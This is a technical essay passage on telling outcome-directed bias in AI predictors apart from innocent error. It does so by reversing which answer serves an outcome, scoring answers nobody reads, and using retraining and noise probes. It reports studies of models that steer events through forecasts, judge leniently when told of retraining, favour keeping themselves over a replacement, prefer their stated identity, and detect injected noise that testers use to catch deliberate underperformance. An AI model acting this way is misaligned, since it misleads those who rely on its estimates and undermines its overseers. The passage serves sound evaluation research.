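In this framework, a "random" error is only one in which no test in the chosen class finds a pattern. Suppose half of all patches are certain to fail and half are certain to work, but no efficient computation can tell which is which. A predictor that returns 0.5 for every patch is wrong by 0.5 each time, yet it passes every efficient test. Dwork and colleagues conclude that a learned model can be incorrect in a way that efficient inspection cannot expose. A deliberate distortion could also go undetected if its pattern were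 complex enough.

The tolerance ε can hide large errors on rare questions. If the predictor underestimates the probability of a fault by 0.50 on one patch in a thousand, the average difference is only 0.0005, and the predictor passes with ε = 0.01. A tester who cares about a few high-stakes questions has to examine them as a separate sample. The test also misses a predictor that steers outcomes through accurate answers, as in the random-walk example, because real and simulated outcomes then match perfectly.

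Dwork and colleagues show that auditors who can query a predictor on new inputs may be able to run much stronger tests than auditors with the same computing power who see only its past predictions.

### Fitting a utility function to behaviour

The last approach is to try to infer the outcome from behaviour. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) scores a system by how well its behaviour can be predicted by assuming that it pursues a goal. In the paper's example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and moves toward it 80% of the time. The paper assigns a utility of +1 to getting the cheese and −1 to not getting it, and models the probability of each move as proportional to exp(β × utility), where a higher β means more competent pursuit.

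The best fit is β = ln 2, which predicts the 80% exactly. The average log-probability of the mouse's moves under this model is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for random guessing. The score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that moved at random would score zero. One that always found the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two moves.

The analysis should use a predictor's errors rather than its answers. A perfectly honest predictor leads the company to release sound patches, so its answers would fit that goal very well. In the matched pairs, six of the eight differences favour A, which gives a score of 0.13. But eight coin tosses would score about 0.07 on average, because the method chooses the best-fitting β after seeing the results. The score should therefore be compared with a shuffled baseline, like the range in PowerBench. It is also unsigned, so it would still be 0.13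 if only two of the eight differences favoured A. MacDermott and colleagues mention a version that makes the score negative when a system does worse than random at the supposed goal.

If the goal is unknown, they search over many utility functions, for instance by training a neural network to represent one, and keep the one that best explains the behaviour. This function can differ from the goal that produced the behaviour. In a small grid world, they rewarded an agent for reaching any square in a goal region and then enlarged the region. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewarded only those squares explained its behaviour better than the true reward did.

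According to one of their theorems, if a system can affect a distant outcome only through certain intermediate variables, it scores at least as high for those variables as for the outcome. So if the predictor can raise A's profits only through the company's release decisions, a tester can look for a goal of influencing those decisions without guessing that profits are the aim.

The score still depends heavily on the choice of variables. Any system that always responds in the same way gets the maximum score for a goal defined over its own outputs, but that score doesn't show which outcomes in the world the system pursues. If the tester leaves out the variable that the system pursues, the score may be misleadingly low. Computing the score also requires the ability to try different behaviours in the environment, and may be impractical for large problems.

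A fitted goal may also hold only under the conditions of the test. For example, a predictor may appear to prefer A when it really favours quick releases. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions like those Kenton and colleagues use could separate true goals from ones that merely coincide with them.

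## Changing what an answer would bring about

An experimenter can separate the part of a bias that is directed at an outcome from the part that isn't by changing which answer serves the outcome while keeping the evidence the same. Suppose the named outcome is again that the company releases A's patches instead of B's. The company takes pairs of equally risky patches, one from A and one from B, and asks for the chance that each is faulty, once under each of its two release rules. A low estimate helps the patch's supplier under the normal rule, while a high estimate helps under the reversed rule, which applies to the security staff's practice system.

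A coin toss should decide which rule applies, and the context should mention the toss. Otherwise the rule could be evidence about a batch's risk, because a company might send its riskiest batches to the practice system. With a coin toss, the posterior is the same under both rules, so a consequence-invariant predictor returns the same estimates.

### The difference of differences

For each rule, let the gap be the mean error on B's patches minus the mean error on A's. Both parts of the bias contribute to the gap, but only the outcome-directed part changes sign when the rule changes. Therefore

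outcome-directed part = (gap under the normal rule − gap under the reversed rule) / 4

The divisor is 4 because each gap contains the bias twice, once for each supplier, and the reversal doubles it again. Adding the two gaps instead of subtracting them gives the part of the error that is not due to the bias. The table shows four predictors, with errors in hundredths. Under the normal rule they are identical, with a b of 0.02.

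| Predictor | Normal rule (A, B) | Reversed rule (A, B) | Gaps | Outcome-directed part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Innocent bias only | −3, +1 | −3, +1 | +4, +4 | 0 |
| Innocent bias, and the reversed rule's wording raises every estimate | −3, +1 | −1, +3 | +4, +4 | 0 |
| Outcome-directed distortion only | −3, +1 | +1, −3 | +4, −4 | 2 |
| Mostly innocent bias, some distortion | −3, +1 | −2, 0 | +4, +2 | 0.5 |

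The company can calculate the outcome-directed part without knowing the posterior. The code is the same under both rules, so the posterior cancels when the company subtracts one estimate from the other. The design therefore works on real patches, for which every substitute reference has its own biases. To see how large the result would be by chance, the company can run a permutation test that swaps the two rules at random within each pair of patches.

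### Placebo changes

The second row of the table shows why the company needs both suppliers. Language models react to small changes in wording, so someone who tested only A's patches would see the errors move from −3 to −1 and might suspect a distortion.

A single sentence in the instructions can have a large effect on a model's conclusions. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), AI agents examined the same data to decide whether a signal could predict investment returns, but their instructions sometimes included a sentence about earlier research. The model Opus reached a positive conclusion 32% of the time when the sentence said that predicting returns was very unlikely to work, 46% without the sentence, and 61% when it said that earlier research had found a real signal. This sentence was about the evidence, so some reaction to it was reasonable. A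 sentence about stakes should not hint at what the evidence will show. For example, "We need faulty patches" could suggest that the batch has many of them.

Subtracting the gaps removes wording effects that are equal for both suppliers, but not those that differ between them, as when the network associates the words "security staff" with a news story about A. A placebo change helps to detect such effects. The company could say that staff will file the patches with the highest estimates in a second folder for security staff. This description uses similar words, but the filing does not affect any release. The company could also describe the reversed rule and add that nobody will act on these particular estimates, which is the check that Kenton and colleagues add to their causal definition. If the gap moves as much in these versions as under the real reversed rule, the wording explains the movement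 better than the outcome does.

### When the answer changes the event

The design works because whether the code contains a fault is settled before the predictor answers. But the chance of an outage depends on the answer, and sometimes no answer is right. Suppose a patch has a 30% chance of causing an outage if the company releases it, and the company releases only patches with estimates below 0.18. An answer of 0.30 stops the release and makes the chance 0, while an answer of 0 allows the release and makes the chance 30%.

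Changing the release rule changes the correct answer to such a question, so even an honest predictor would change its estimates, which a tester could mistake for distortion. The simplest remedy is to ask about facts that the answer cannot affect, such as the fault itself. When the company needs to know about the outage, it can ask what the chance of an outage would be if the predictor answered 0.10. For this patch the correct reply is 0.30, whatever the predictor would have answered to the original question.

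Bengio and colleagues require the Scientist AI to handle questions of this form, which they write as do(answer = q). The "do" means that someone sets the answer to q from outside. Without it, the network might treat q as evidence about the code, because a predictor would answer 0.10 only about a fairly safe patch. Setting the answer can change the estimates for later events but should not affect those for earlier ones. A further check is therefore that the estimated chance of a fault should be the same whether the answer is set to 0.05 or 0.50. The same q can lead to different actions under different release rules, so a tester who compares rules should also state what the company does with the patch.

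If several values of q would remain correct after their release, Bengio and colleagues let software outside the predictor choose between them by explicit criteria. If none would, the software can choose a q that comes close. This fallback would work poorly for the risky patch. An answer of 0.17 differs from the resulting chance by 0.13, and an answer of 0.18 differs by 0.18, so the closest answer would lead to the patch's release. The answer to the fixed question, 0.30, is more useful to the company, and a guardrail would need that answer to block the release.

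### Why scoring on outcomes can reward steering

A proper scoring rule rewards honesty only if the forecast does not affect the event. Researchers call forecasts that do affect it performative. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) proved that the performative forecast with the best expected score is usually not honest. They count a forecast as honest if it matches the forecaster's own belief about the event once the forecast is public.

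In one of their examples, a newspaper publishes an AI's estimate p of the chance of a bank run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. The actual chance is then

f(p) = p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The answers 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are self-consistent. With the logarithmic loss, the expected loss is 0.325 for an answer of 0.1 or 0.9 and 0.673 for an answer of 0.6, because an event with a 60% chance is harder to predict. The lowest expected loss, 0.252, comes from answering about 0.97, which is not self-consistent because it makes the actual chance of a bank run 94%. A predictor that minimized its expected loss would therefore exaggerate the danger and cause a run that an answer of 0.1 would probably have avoided. It would do so without any preference for bank runs, because they had become easy to predict.

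*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives an example from medicine. A hospital provides extra care to patients whose predicted chance of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the chance of death is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. The best-scoring prediction is exactly 70%. The patient then gets no extra care and has a 90% chance of dying, which is close enough to the prediction for a fairly good score.

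A predictor asked for two forecasts, one with extra care and one without, can still influence which forecast gets scored if the hospital acts on them. Suppose the honest chances of death are 20% with extra care and 90% without it. If the predictor reports these, the hospital provides the care, and the expected logarithmic loss is 0.50. If the predictor instead says that the chance of death with care is above 90%, the hospital doesn't provide it, and the expected loss falls to 0.33. The false forecast isn't penalized because nobody observes what would have happened with care. The questions that set the answer in advance have the same weakness if people act on the replies and training then scores the predictor on what happens.

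Hudson proposes asking at least two predictors and scoring each by how much more accurate it was than the others. If the hospital makes a choice that is easier to predict, every predictor benefits equally, so none gains an advantage. Suppose one predictor says that the chance of death with care is 95% and another gives the honest 20%. If the hospital acts on the more favourable forecast for each option, it provides care, and the first predictor loses by about 1.9 on average on the logarithmic score. Hudson proves that honest forecasts are an equilibrium under this scoring, and that under his conditions only zero-sum scores of this kind make them one. The proofs assume that all the predictors know the true probabilities.

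He also trained networks in a small artificial world with eight actions and eight outcomes, where training accounted for how each forecast changed the decision. Networks trained with ordinary scores became more accurate about the actions the decision-maker chose but less accurate over all actions. The decision-maker's results also stopped improving early. Zero-sum training avoided both problems. It also reduced steering that a network had already learned, and one version did this faster than removing the incentive did.

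These results concern predictors that gain from influencing what they predict. Consequence-invariant training is meant to exclude such gains. Its requirement also covers choosing between saved versions of the network, so an engineer who kept the version with the best accuracy after release would violate the requirement even if every weight update used only old data. Hudson adds that steering could arise if a network learned to search for high-scoring answers, or generalized badly from historical data to situations it can influence. A tester should therefore include "the event becomes easy to predict" among the outcomes tested.

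### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

Another way to remove the incentive is to score only answers that cannot have any effect. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) use "oracle" for an AI that only answers questions, and call one scored this way a counterfactual oracle. After the oracle answers, there is a small random chance that the answer is hidden from everyone. If it is hidden, an automatic system scores it once the outcome occurs. If people see it, the oracle receives no score. The oracle's best strategy is therefore to predict what would happen if nobody read the answer.

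One test of the idea used 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the forecast, the first company's profit was 25, the second's was 24, and so on down to 0. If investors saw it, the profit was 70% of that amount plus 60% of the forecast. For a company that would otherwise earn 6, a forecast of 6 therefore led to a profit of 7.8. The self-consistent forecast was 10.5, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. A small network learned to predict profits almost perfectly when nobody saw the forecasts, but its error never approached zero when investors saw them.

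The oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer, which suits warnings well. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want to act on the forecast so that it doesn't come true. The paper also describes a version in which answers are hidden only in the AI's planning model, so no real answer has to stay hidden. In the original version, nobody may put the same question to a second oracle after hiding the first one's answer. Otherwise, the first oracle would predict a world in which people read the second one's answer.

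Hidden answers are also useful for testing. If the company hides a random tenth of the estimates and handles those patches by a fixed procedure, the estimates cannot have influenced the outcomes, which can then serve as a reference. If the context says in advance which estimates will stay hidden, those questions also serve as a control in which nobody acts on the answer. The comparison still needs questions whose estimates are shown, because the hidden ones cannot reveal how the predictor answers when it has influence.

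### Telling a model what its verdict will do

The closest experiment to the patch design uses safety verdicts instead of probabilities. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) had three language models judge whether 1,520 responses from AI systems were safe. They kept the responses fixed and varied a short passage in the judge's instructions. In separate versions, they told the judge that models with low scores would be retrained, that models with low scores would be permanently withdrawn from use, or that models with high safety scores would be released to millions of users. The baseline mentioned no consequences.

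The judges became slightly more lenient. In the most extreme case, a version of DeepSeek-R1 rated 33.1% of the subtly harmful responses unsafe in the baseline but only 23.3% after the passage about millions of users. The detailed results for the two safety benchmarks contain 72 comparisons with the baseline. The share of unsafe verdicts fell in 46 of them, rose in 16 and stayed the same in 10. The average change for each judge and passage was between −0.3 and −2.6 percentage points, smaller than the −2.2 to −3.5 in the paper's summary. Gupta and colleagues treat the 72 comparisons as independent in their main significance test, but each baseline is used in three of them, so one unusually strict baseline could make the judge look more lenient in all three.

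Gupta and colleagues expected the third passage to make the judges stricter, and they interpret the leniency as a general reaction to high stakes. But a lenient verdict helps the judged model in all three versions, either by sparing it from retraining or removal or by giving it more users, so the direction label stays the same if the named outcome is that the judged model does well. The experiment cannot distinguish a wish to help that model from a reaction to an alarming passage. Reversing the direction would require a version in which a low safety score helped the model, and a placebo would require an equally urgent passage in which the verdict had no consequences.

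They also searched DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning in 4,560 judgments for signs that it had considered the stakes, and found none. But the search list included ordinary words such as "consequence" and "production". It would be surprising if none of these appeared in so much text about harmful requests, so the search may have failed.

Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, reversed which answer would favor the model giving it. They gave 23 models the test scores of two AI systems and asked whether a company should replace the older system with the newer one, which was slightly better on average. Each model answered once as the system in use and once as its possible replacement. The scores were the same both times, so the decision should not depend on the role.

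Migliarini and colleagues counted how often a model chose to keep the old system when it was given the role of that system, but to replace it when given the role of the replacement. Across 1,000 scenarios, the rate ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4. A model that answered at random would score 25%, but it would equally often make the opposite reversal, favoring the other system in both roles. The researchers report that such reversals were extremely rare. They also asked the models to decide without being given either role. Answers given as the replacement mostly agreed with these neutral answers, while the most biased models often disagreed with their neutral answers when given the role of the old system.

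A role may also prompt a model to argue for its assigned side, as a lawyer would. Telling one Qwen model to put the company's interests above its own reduced its rate from 76.6% to 48.3%. A low rate also doesn't prove that a model weighs the evidence. For nearly every real competitor it considered, including some with worse reported scores, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to be replaced in at least half of the trials. Its answers were consistent across roles, but agreeing to a worse replacement is still wrong. Migliarini and colleagues acknowledge that they measure choices, not motives.

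### Changing a model's stated identity

In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) changed which system a model took itself to be. In most of their experiments, a model received a list of positive and negative words and wrote one of two names, such as GPT or Gemini, after each word. A score of 1 means the model always paired its own name with the positive words and the rival's with the negative ones, and 0.5 means no preference.

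On its public website, GPT-4o scored 0.98 for preferring itself to Gemini. Through the programming interface, where the instructions did not name the model, it scored 0.53. The score rose to 0.94 when the instructions said it was ChatGPT and fell to 0.002 when they said it was Gemini, meaning it paired nearly all the positive words with Gemini. The preference therefore followed the stated identity rather than the real one. The effect was weaker in Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose preference for itself over GPT fell from 0.99 to 0.56 when the instructions called it ChatGPT.

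Lehr and colleagues checked several other explanations. To test whether mentioning a name simply makes it seem more positive, they used the statement "You are not ChatGPT", which did not create the same preference for GPT. The effect also appeared for Kingo, a model they had invented, so it does not depend on praise for a real product in the training data. Instructions to be neutral and unbiased barely reduced the effect.

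They then asked the models for ratings on realistic decisions about security software, a medical chatbot and a job candidate who had praised one of the models. This part follows the patch design, with the stated identity in place of the release rule. The table shows how much safer, on a seven-point scale, each model rated a chatbot that ran on its real self than one that ran on its rival. The last two columns apply the formula for the difference of differences.

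| Rater | Gap when told its real identity | Gap when told it was the rival | Part that follows the identity | Fixed part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, with Gemini as rival | +0.15 | −0.55 | 0.17 | −0.10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, with GPT as rival | −0.06 | −0.33 | 0.07 | −0.10 |

Gemini seemed to have no preference for itself under its real identity, because the gap was small, negative and not significant. But Gemini also tended to rate the GPT chatbot higher whatever identity it was given, and this hid a preference for whichever chatbot it was told it was. Lehr and colleagues found a statistically significant effect of identity in 11 of their 12 comparisons, and an effect in the same direction in the twelfth.

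These changes affect what the model identifies as itself, but not what its ratings would bring about. A model that associates "me" with "good" would give the same ratings even if nobody used them. Lehr and colleagues did not test models that were told their ratings would have no effect. Their results therefore show a bias toward whatever the model identifies as itself, but not that it gives high ratings to get the chatbot adopted.

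### The two-urn experiment

Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, had a language model play a game in which they could calculate the value of every piece of evidence. One urn contains mostly red chips, and the other contains the same share of blue chips. The model learns the prior probability of each urn and sees a chip from the urn in play. Another participant draws from the same urn and reports a colour, which the model cannot check. The model must rate the participant's reliability from 0 to 1 and then estimate which urn is in play.

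Suppose the red urn contains 70% red chips, the blue urn contains 30%, and the model starts by giving each urn a 50% chance. If the model sees a red chip itself, the chance of the red urn rises to 70%. If a participant who tells the truth 80% of the time reports a red chip, the chance rises to only 62%, because the probability of that report is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62 under the red urn and 0.38 under the blue one. If the participant tells the truth only half the time, the chance stays at 50%. Participants in the experiment told the truth 80% of the time, but the models did not know this. Bayes' rule therefore determines how far a report should move the estimate at any stated reliability, but not which reliability the model should have chosen. The evidence of bias comes from comparing the models' choices across descriptions.

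The experiment varied only the description of the participant. It used 22 versions: one with no details, four placebos such as "who is left-handed", nine with a word for race, ethnicity or nationality, and eight that combined Black or white, male or female, and professor or schoolchild. Ten configurations of OpenAI and Anthropic models each played 30 sessions with each description, for a total of 6,600 sessions in English. The urns, chips and reports were the same for every configuration. Another 2,760 sessions were in Spanish.

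Many answers were exactly 0.5, but almost none fell between 0.5 and 0.6. Arnold and colleagues conclude that an answer of 0.5 reflects a separate decision not to assess the participant, which they call declining. The table compares participants described as Black with those described as white in six configurations, with 150 sessions for each group. The last column shows the difference in mean trust over all sessions, including those in which the model declined.

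| Configuration | Declined (Black, white) | Trust when assessed (Black, white) | Mean trust, Black minus white |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 luna, high effort | 46%, 9% | 0.85, 0.81 | −0.094 |
| GPT-5.6 luna, low effort | 34%, 13% | 0.84, 0.81 | −0.044 |
| GPT-5.6 terra, low effort | 35%, 47% | 0.99, 1.00 | +0.055 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76%, 73% | 0.93, 0.93 | −0.014 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, high effort | 39%, 29% | 0.78, 0.76 | −0.018 |
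| Claude Opus 5, high effort | 0%, 0% | 0.91, 0.86 | +0.050 |

The widest gap, 46% against 9%, was in luna at high effort. When it did assess Black-described participants, it trusted them slightly more than white-described ones, so someone who excluded the declined sessions would conclude that it favoured Black participants by 0.04, although it gave their reports less weight overall. A test of a predictor therefore has to count every answer that contains no real estimate, including refusals. Claude Fable 5.1 refused to respond at all in 66% of sessions with Black-described participants and 41% of those with white-described ones. Suppose the patch predictor's estimates are all correct, but it abstains on 30% of B's patches and 5% of A's. If the company sends back every patch without an estimate, the abstentions favour A, and analysing the errors can't detect this bias.

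Even an average over all sessions can hide the difference. In the same configuration, luna declined to assess the Black male professor in 27% of sessions and the white one in 10%. When it did give an assessment, its trust estimates were higher for the Black professor, so the mean over all sessions was 0.77 for both. Testers should therefore report the abstention rate and the errors in the remaining answers separately before combining them, because each can show a bias that disappears in the combined figure.

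In another part of the experiment, the game lasted several rounds and models were told that they would be scored on the accuracy of their stated reliability. When luna at low effort was never told which reports were true, this announcement raised its rate of declining to between 97% and 100%. Haiku declined less often after the same announcement, and Opus did not change. Telling a model how its answer will be used can therefore shift all its estimates, which is why the patch design compares the suppliers under each rule. When the models were told after each round whether the report was true, the difference in trust between participants described as Black and those described as white fell below 0.02 by the last rounds in four of five configurations.

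The main experiment changes the descriptions but not the consequences of an answer, so no answer serves any outcome better than another. It therefore shows a bias without showing that the bias serves a goal. Arnold and colleagues attribute the declining to training against the use of protected attributes, which would be an innocent cause in the sense of the patch example, however harmful its effects. To test for a goal, an experimenter could keep the description fixed and toss a coin to decide whether a high estimate for the red urn leads the company to buy from A or from B. The chips and reports would be the same in both cases, so Bayes' rule would give the same answer and would not explain an estimate that changed with the supplier.

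## Finding the source of a bias by repeated runs and retraining

Suppose the company has measured a b of 0.02 in A's favour and wants to know the cause. The bias may be random error, either in how the network answered or in how its training turned out. It may come from data that many networks share, such as praise for A's code. Or it may be an outcome-directed distortion. Changing the stakes tests for a distortion directly, but misses one that doesn't respond to the context. Rerunning or retraining the predictor gives further evidence. The table shows the results to expect from each cause.

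| Comparison | Random error | Bias from shared data | Outcome-directed distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many answers from one network | Averages out if it comes from sampling, remains if it comes from training | Remains | Usually remains |
| Retraining from other random seeds | b varies around zero | b has the same sign in most networks | Same sign if training rewards it, only in a few networks if it arose by accident |
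| Networks from other developers | Little agreement | Agreement where the data overlap | Little agreement, unless similar data or training produced the same goal |
| More computation per answer | Usually shrinks | Can shrink, remain or grow | Remains or grows |
| Before and after post-training | b shifts unpredictably | Mostly present before | Can appear at either stage |
| Noise inside the network | Estimates scatter more | b changes gradually | b may vanish suddenly |

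No row identifies a distortion on its own, because another cause can always produce the same result.

### Many answers from one network

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. By asking about one patch many times, the company can split the average squared error into two parts:

mean of e² = (mean of e)² + variance of e

Suppose the posterior is 0.20 and the answers average 0.17 with a standard deviation of 0.04. The squared bias is 0.0009 and the variance is 0.0016, so variance makes up 64% of the mean squared error. Averaging 16 answers cuts the variance to 0.0001 and its share to 10%, but the mean error is still −0.03. This remaining error includes the effects of everything fixed in the weights, even chance effects of training. To find b, the company still has to compare the mean errors on A's and B's patches.

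A network that makes no random choices when computing its estimate gives the same answer every time, so repeating the question provides no new information. The Scientist AI's predictor could be deterministic or random, since Bengio and colleagues allow it to return an estimate directly or to average over a small random sample of proposed explanations.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) used this split in *The Hot Mess of AI* to study whether AI systems fail consistently or erratically. They call the variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence". They collected at least 30 answers per question from Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. They also trained their own small networks.

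| Task | What counts as error | Change in the variance share |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA, difficult science questions | Probability not given to the correct choice | Rises with the length of the reasoning |
| SWE-bench, 500 programming tasks | Failed tests of the code | Rises with the number of actions |
| Questions about AI safety, such as being disconnected | Departures from the answer labelled as safe | Rises with the length of the reasoning, with more noise |
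| MMLU, general knowledge | Probability not given to the correct choice | Falls in larger models on easy questions, stays level or rises on the hardest |
| Small networks trained to imitate an optimization algorithm | Distance from the optimum | Rises with each step, and with network size |

In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues took 320 answers per GPQA question from o4-mini and averaged up to 32 at a time. The variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, while the bias stayed the same, as in the patch example.

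Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced systems fail on hard tasks, the failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But models reason longer on harder questions, which could explain the trend, so they also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts had a much higher variance share, although they were about as accurate. The forum post *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long chain of plausible reasoning can justify more of the answer choices than a short one, which would explain the result without any appeal to the models themselves.

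### Why the variance share does not reveal a goal

An error can be consistent without serving any goal. The network trained with double weight on faulty patches returns 0.333 every time, regardless of who benefits. RobertM makes the same point in the forum post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, arguing that a broken model that always gives the same output counts as fully coherent.

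A high variance share doesn't rule out outcome-directed distortion either. Suppose every posterior is 0.20 and the estimates are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.10, but a distortion lowers supplier A's estimates by 0.01 and raises supplier B's by 0.01. Variance then makes up 99% of the squared error. If the company releases patches with estimates below 0.18, it still releases 46% of A's patches and only 38% of B's. Over 10,000 patches from each supplier, A gets about 780 more releases, because the small shift accumulates over that many decisions while the random errors largely cancel.

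Errors can also be coordinated within a session but change direction between sessions. Suppose a predictor evaluates ten patches from each supplier per session, and every error is 0.05 in size. In half of the sessions all 20 errors favour A, and in the other half they all favour B. The mean error on each patch is zero, so the split attributes all the error to variance. But b is +0.05 or −0.05 in every session, whereas 20 independent errors of that size would give b a standard deviation of only 0.011. The company should therefore calculate b for each session and check whether it varies more than it would if the errors were independent.

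In a reply to RobertM's post, a member of the research team accepted that "coherence" was a confusing name for consistency across repeated samples. The researcher distinguished this from consistency among the errors within one transcript, which the team did not study in the paper.

Hägele and colleagues suggest splitting the bias further, into the model's departure from its training objective and the objective's departure from what the designers intended. If the designers wanted calibrated estimates, the bias from giving faulty patches double weight would belong to the second part. A hidden goal could produce the first part, but so could limited network capacity.

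### Retraining from other seeds

A random seed is a number that determines the random choices in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. Retraining with other seeds shows how much of b comes from the random choices in one training run.

*Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) found that a trained network keeps a trace of the biases in its random starting weights, which is weak but stronger than the chance resemblance to a network that started from another seed. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how far the predictions of language models differ between seeds. Larger models diverged and then grew more alike again late in training, while smaller ones never did. Agreement was also weaker on infrequent words, so a bias on rare questions is more likely to be specific to one seed.

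If b has the same sign in every retrained network, it is unlikely to be an accident. Six networks would all have the same sign by chance about 3% of the time, but three would 25% of the time. The shared cause could still be the data, the loss or a goal that training rewards.

A bias found in only one network could come from an accidental goal or be an ordinary accident. Bengio and colleagues argue that dangerous predictors are rare, which implies that an accidental goal would appear in few training runs. If it appears in 1% of runs, ten retrained networks will all be free of it about 90% of the time. The original network would then stand out, just as it would if its bias were an ordinary accident. The company should therefore test the original network with a stakes change instead of dismissing its bias as noise.

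### Errors shared across developers

Models from different developers differ in their seed, their design and part of their data. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong.

| Source of the multiple-choice answers | Models | Questions | Agreement when both are wrong | Expected from random wrong answers |
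|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33.3% |

Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, so part of this agreement would arise even between unrelated models. But Kim and colleagues also found that models from the same company or with the same basic architecture agreed more. More accurate models agreed more on their errors even after accounting for these factors. In a third test, 20 models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions, and their departures from human ratings were also correlated.

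*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared probability forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77. Like the correlations Li and colleagues reported, this figure overstates the shared bias, because Spiro measured errors against outcomes.

The average errors are more informative. All three models overestimated the chance of "Yes", by 0.118, 0.071 and 0.140. This is a common error (a), since "Yes" does not serve the same outcome on every question. Spiro suggests that the models inherited human biases from their training data. Before ChatGPT's release, the human forecasters' errors varied across subjects in a similar way to the models' (correlation 0.87), but the comparison covers only five subjects and is not quite significant (p = 0.053).

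Models trained on the same data can also acquire the same goals from it. Bengio and colleagues warn that models trained to predict human text may learn to imitate human drives such as self-preservation. If models from several developers all underestimated the risks of keeping an AI system running, the cause could be opinions that are common in the text or an imitated drive for self-preservation.

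### More computation per answer

An error caused by too little computation should shrink as the predictor uses more computation, though not necessarily with every increase. A distortion might grow instead, because a network with more computation could compute more accurately which answer helps A.

Errors that aren't directed at an outcome can also grow as a model reasons for longer. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025), the open model gpt-oss-20b reasoned briefly about a question on a date and declined to answer. With longer reasoning, it moved from "maybe in 2005" to being fairly sure of that year, and invented details that supported its first guess. *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026) found that a model's characteristic errors persist when it generates answers, reasons about them and evaluates them. More computation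 by the same model therefore adds little independent evidence.

Hägele and colleagues found that a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced the variance share in every model except Sonnet 4, whereas attempts that ran long without a larger budget had a higher share. Sorting answers by length would therefore give a different result from changing the budget, so a tester should assign budgets at random. The tester should also record how much reasoning the model produced, because a requested budget controls it only indirectly. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026), which studies cognitive biases under different budgets, measured actual use for this reason.

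### Before and after post-training

Post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, often rewards answers that human raters prefer, so it could teach a model to influence people. A bias that first appears at this stage is worth investigating, but its timing does not show what caused it. For example, the base and chat models in OptimismBench differed in how much they overclaimed, and overclaiming need not favour either outcome.

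*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) shows that simply comparing a model before and after fine-tuning can mislead about the source of a bias. The study covered 32 cognitive biases in two open models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. One measure concerned belief bias, in which prior beliefs affect judgments of whether an argument is logically valid. On a scale from −1 to 1, the base models scored 0.04 and −0.03. After each developer's fine-tuning on example instructions, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50, which looks like an effect of the instructions.

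The researchers then trained each base model on the other's instructions, using three seeds per combination. Most OLMo versions still had negative scores, and most T5 versions still had positive ones. Fine-tuning brought out the bias, but the base model largely determined its direction.

Across all 32 biases, models built on the same base also resembled each other more than models trained on the same instructions did. A standard measure of how well such groups separate (maximum 1) was 0.104 for grouping by base model and 0.028 for grouping by instructions. Both values are low, so the groups overlap considerably. Individual biases also varied in size between seeds, and some were large in one seed but nearly absent in another. Itzhak and colleagues updated only a small set of added weights to save computation, and they did not repeat the original pretraining. Their two main base models differ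 in both architecture and data, so the experiment does not show that the data alone caused the direction.

For the patch predictor, the company could fine-tune each of two base models on each of two data sets, one with praise for A and one without. If b varied with the data set, the praise would be the likely cause. If b varied with the base model, the company would have to look for the cause in pretraining.

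### Adding noise to the network

A tester can also add noise to the activations, the intermediate numbers that a network computes between the question and the answer. Weak noise might disrupt a distortion that depends on several precise steps but leave a simple association between A and good code intact. Researchers have added noise to a network's weights to look for models that deliberately underperform.

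This reasoning assumes that the network does not react to the noise as a signal. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether eight open models could report such disturbances. Dropout sets a random share of the activations to zero and scales up the rest, while Gaussian noise adds a random number to each. The researchers disturbed the activations on one of two sentences and asked the model which sentence it was. Each of the eight models reached about 80% accuracy or more at some strength of disturbance, and most reached 100%.

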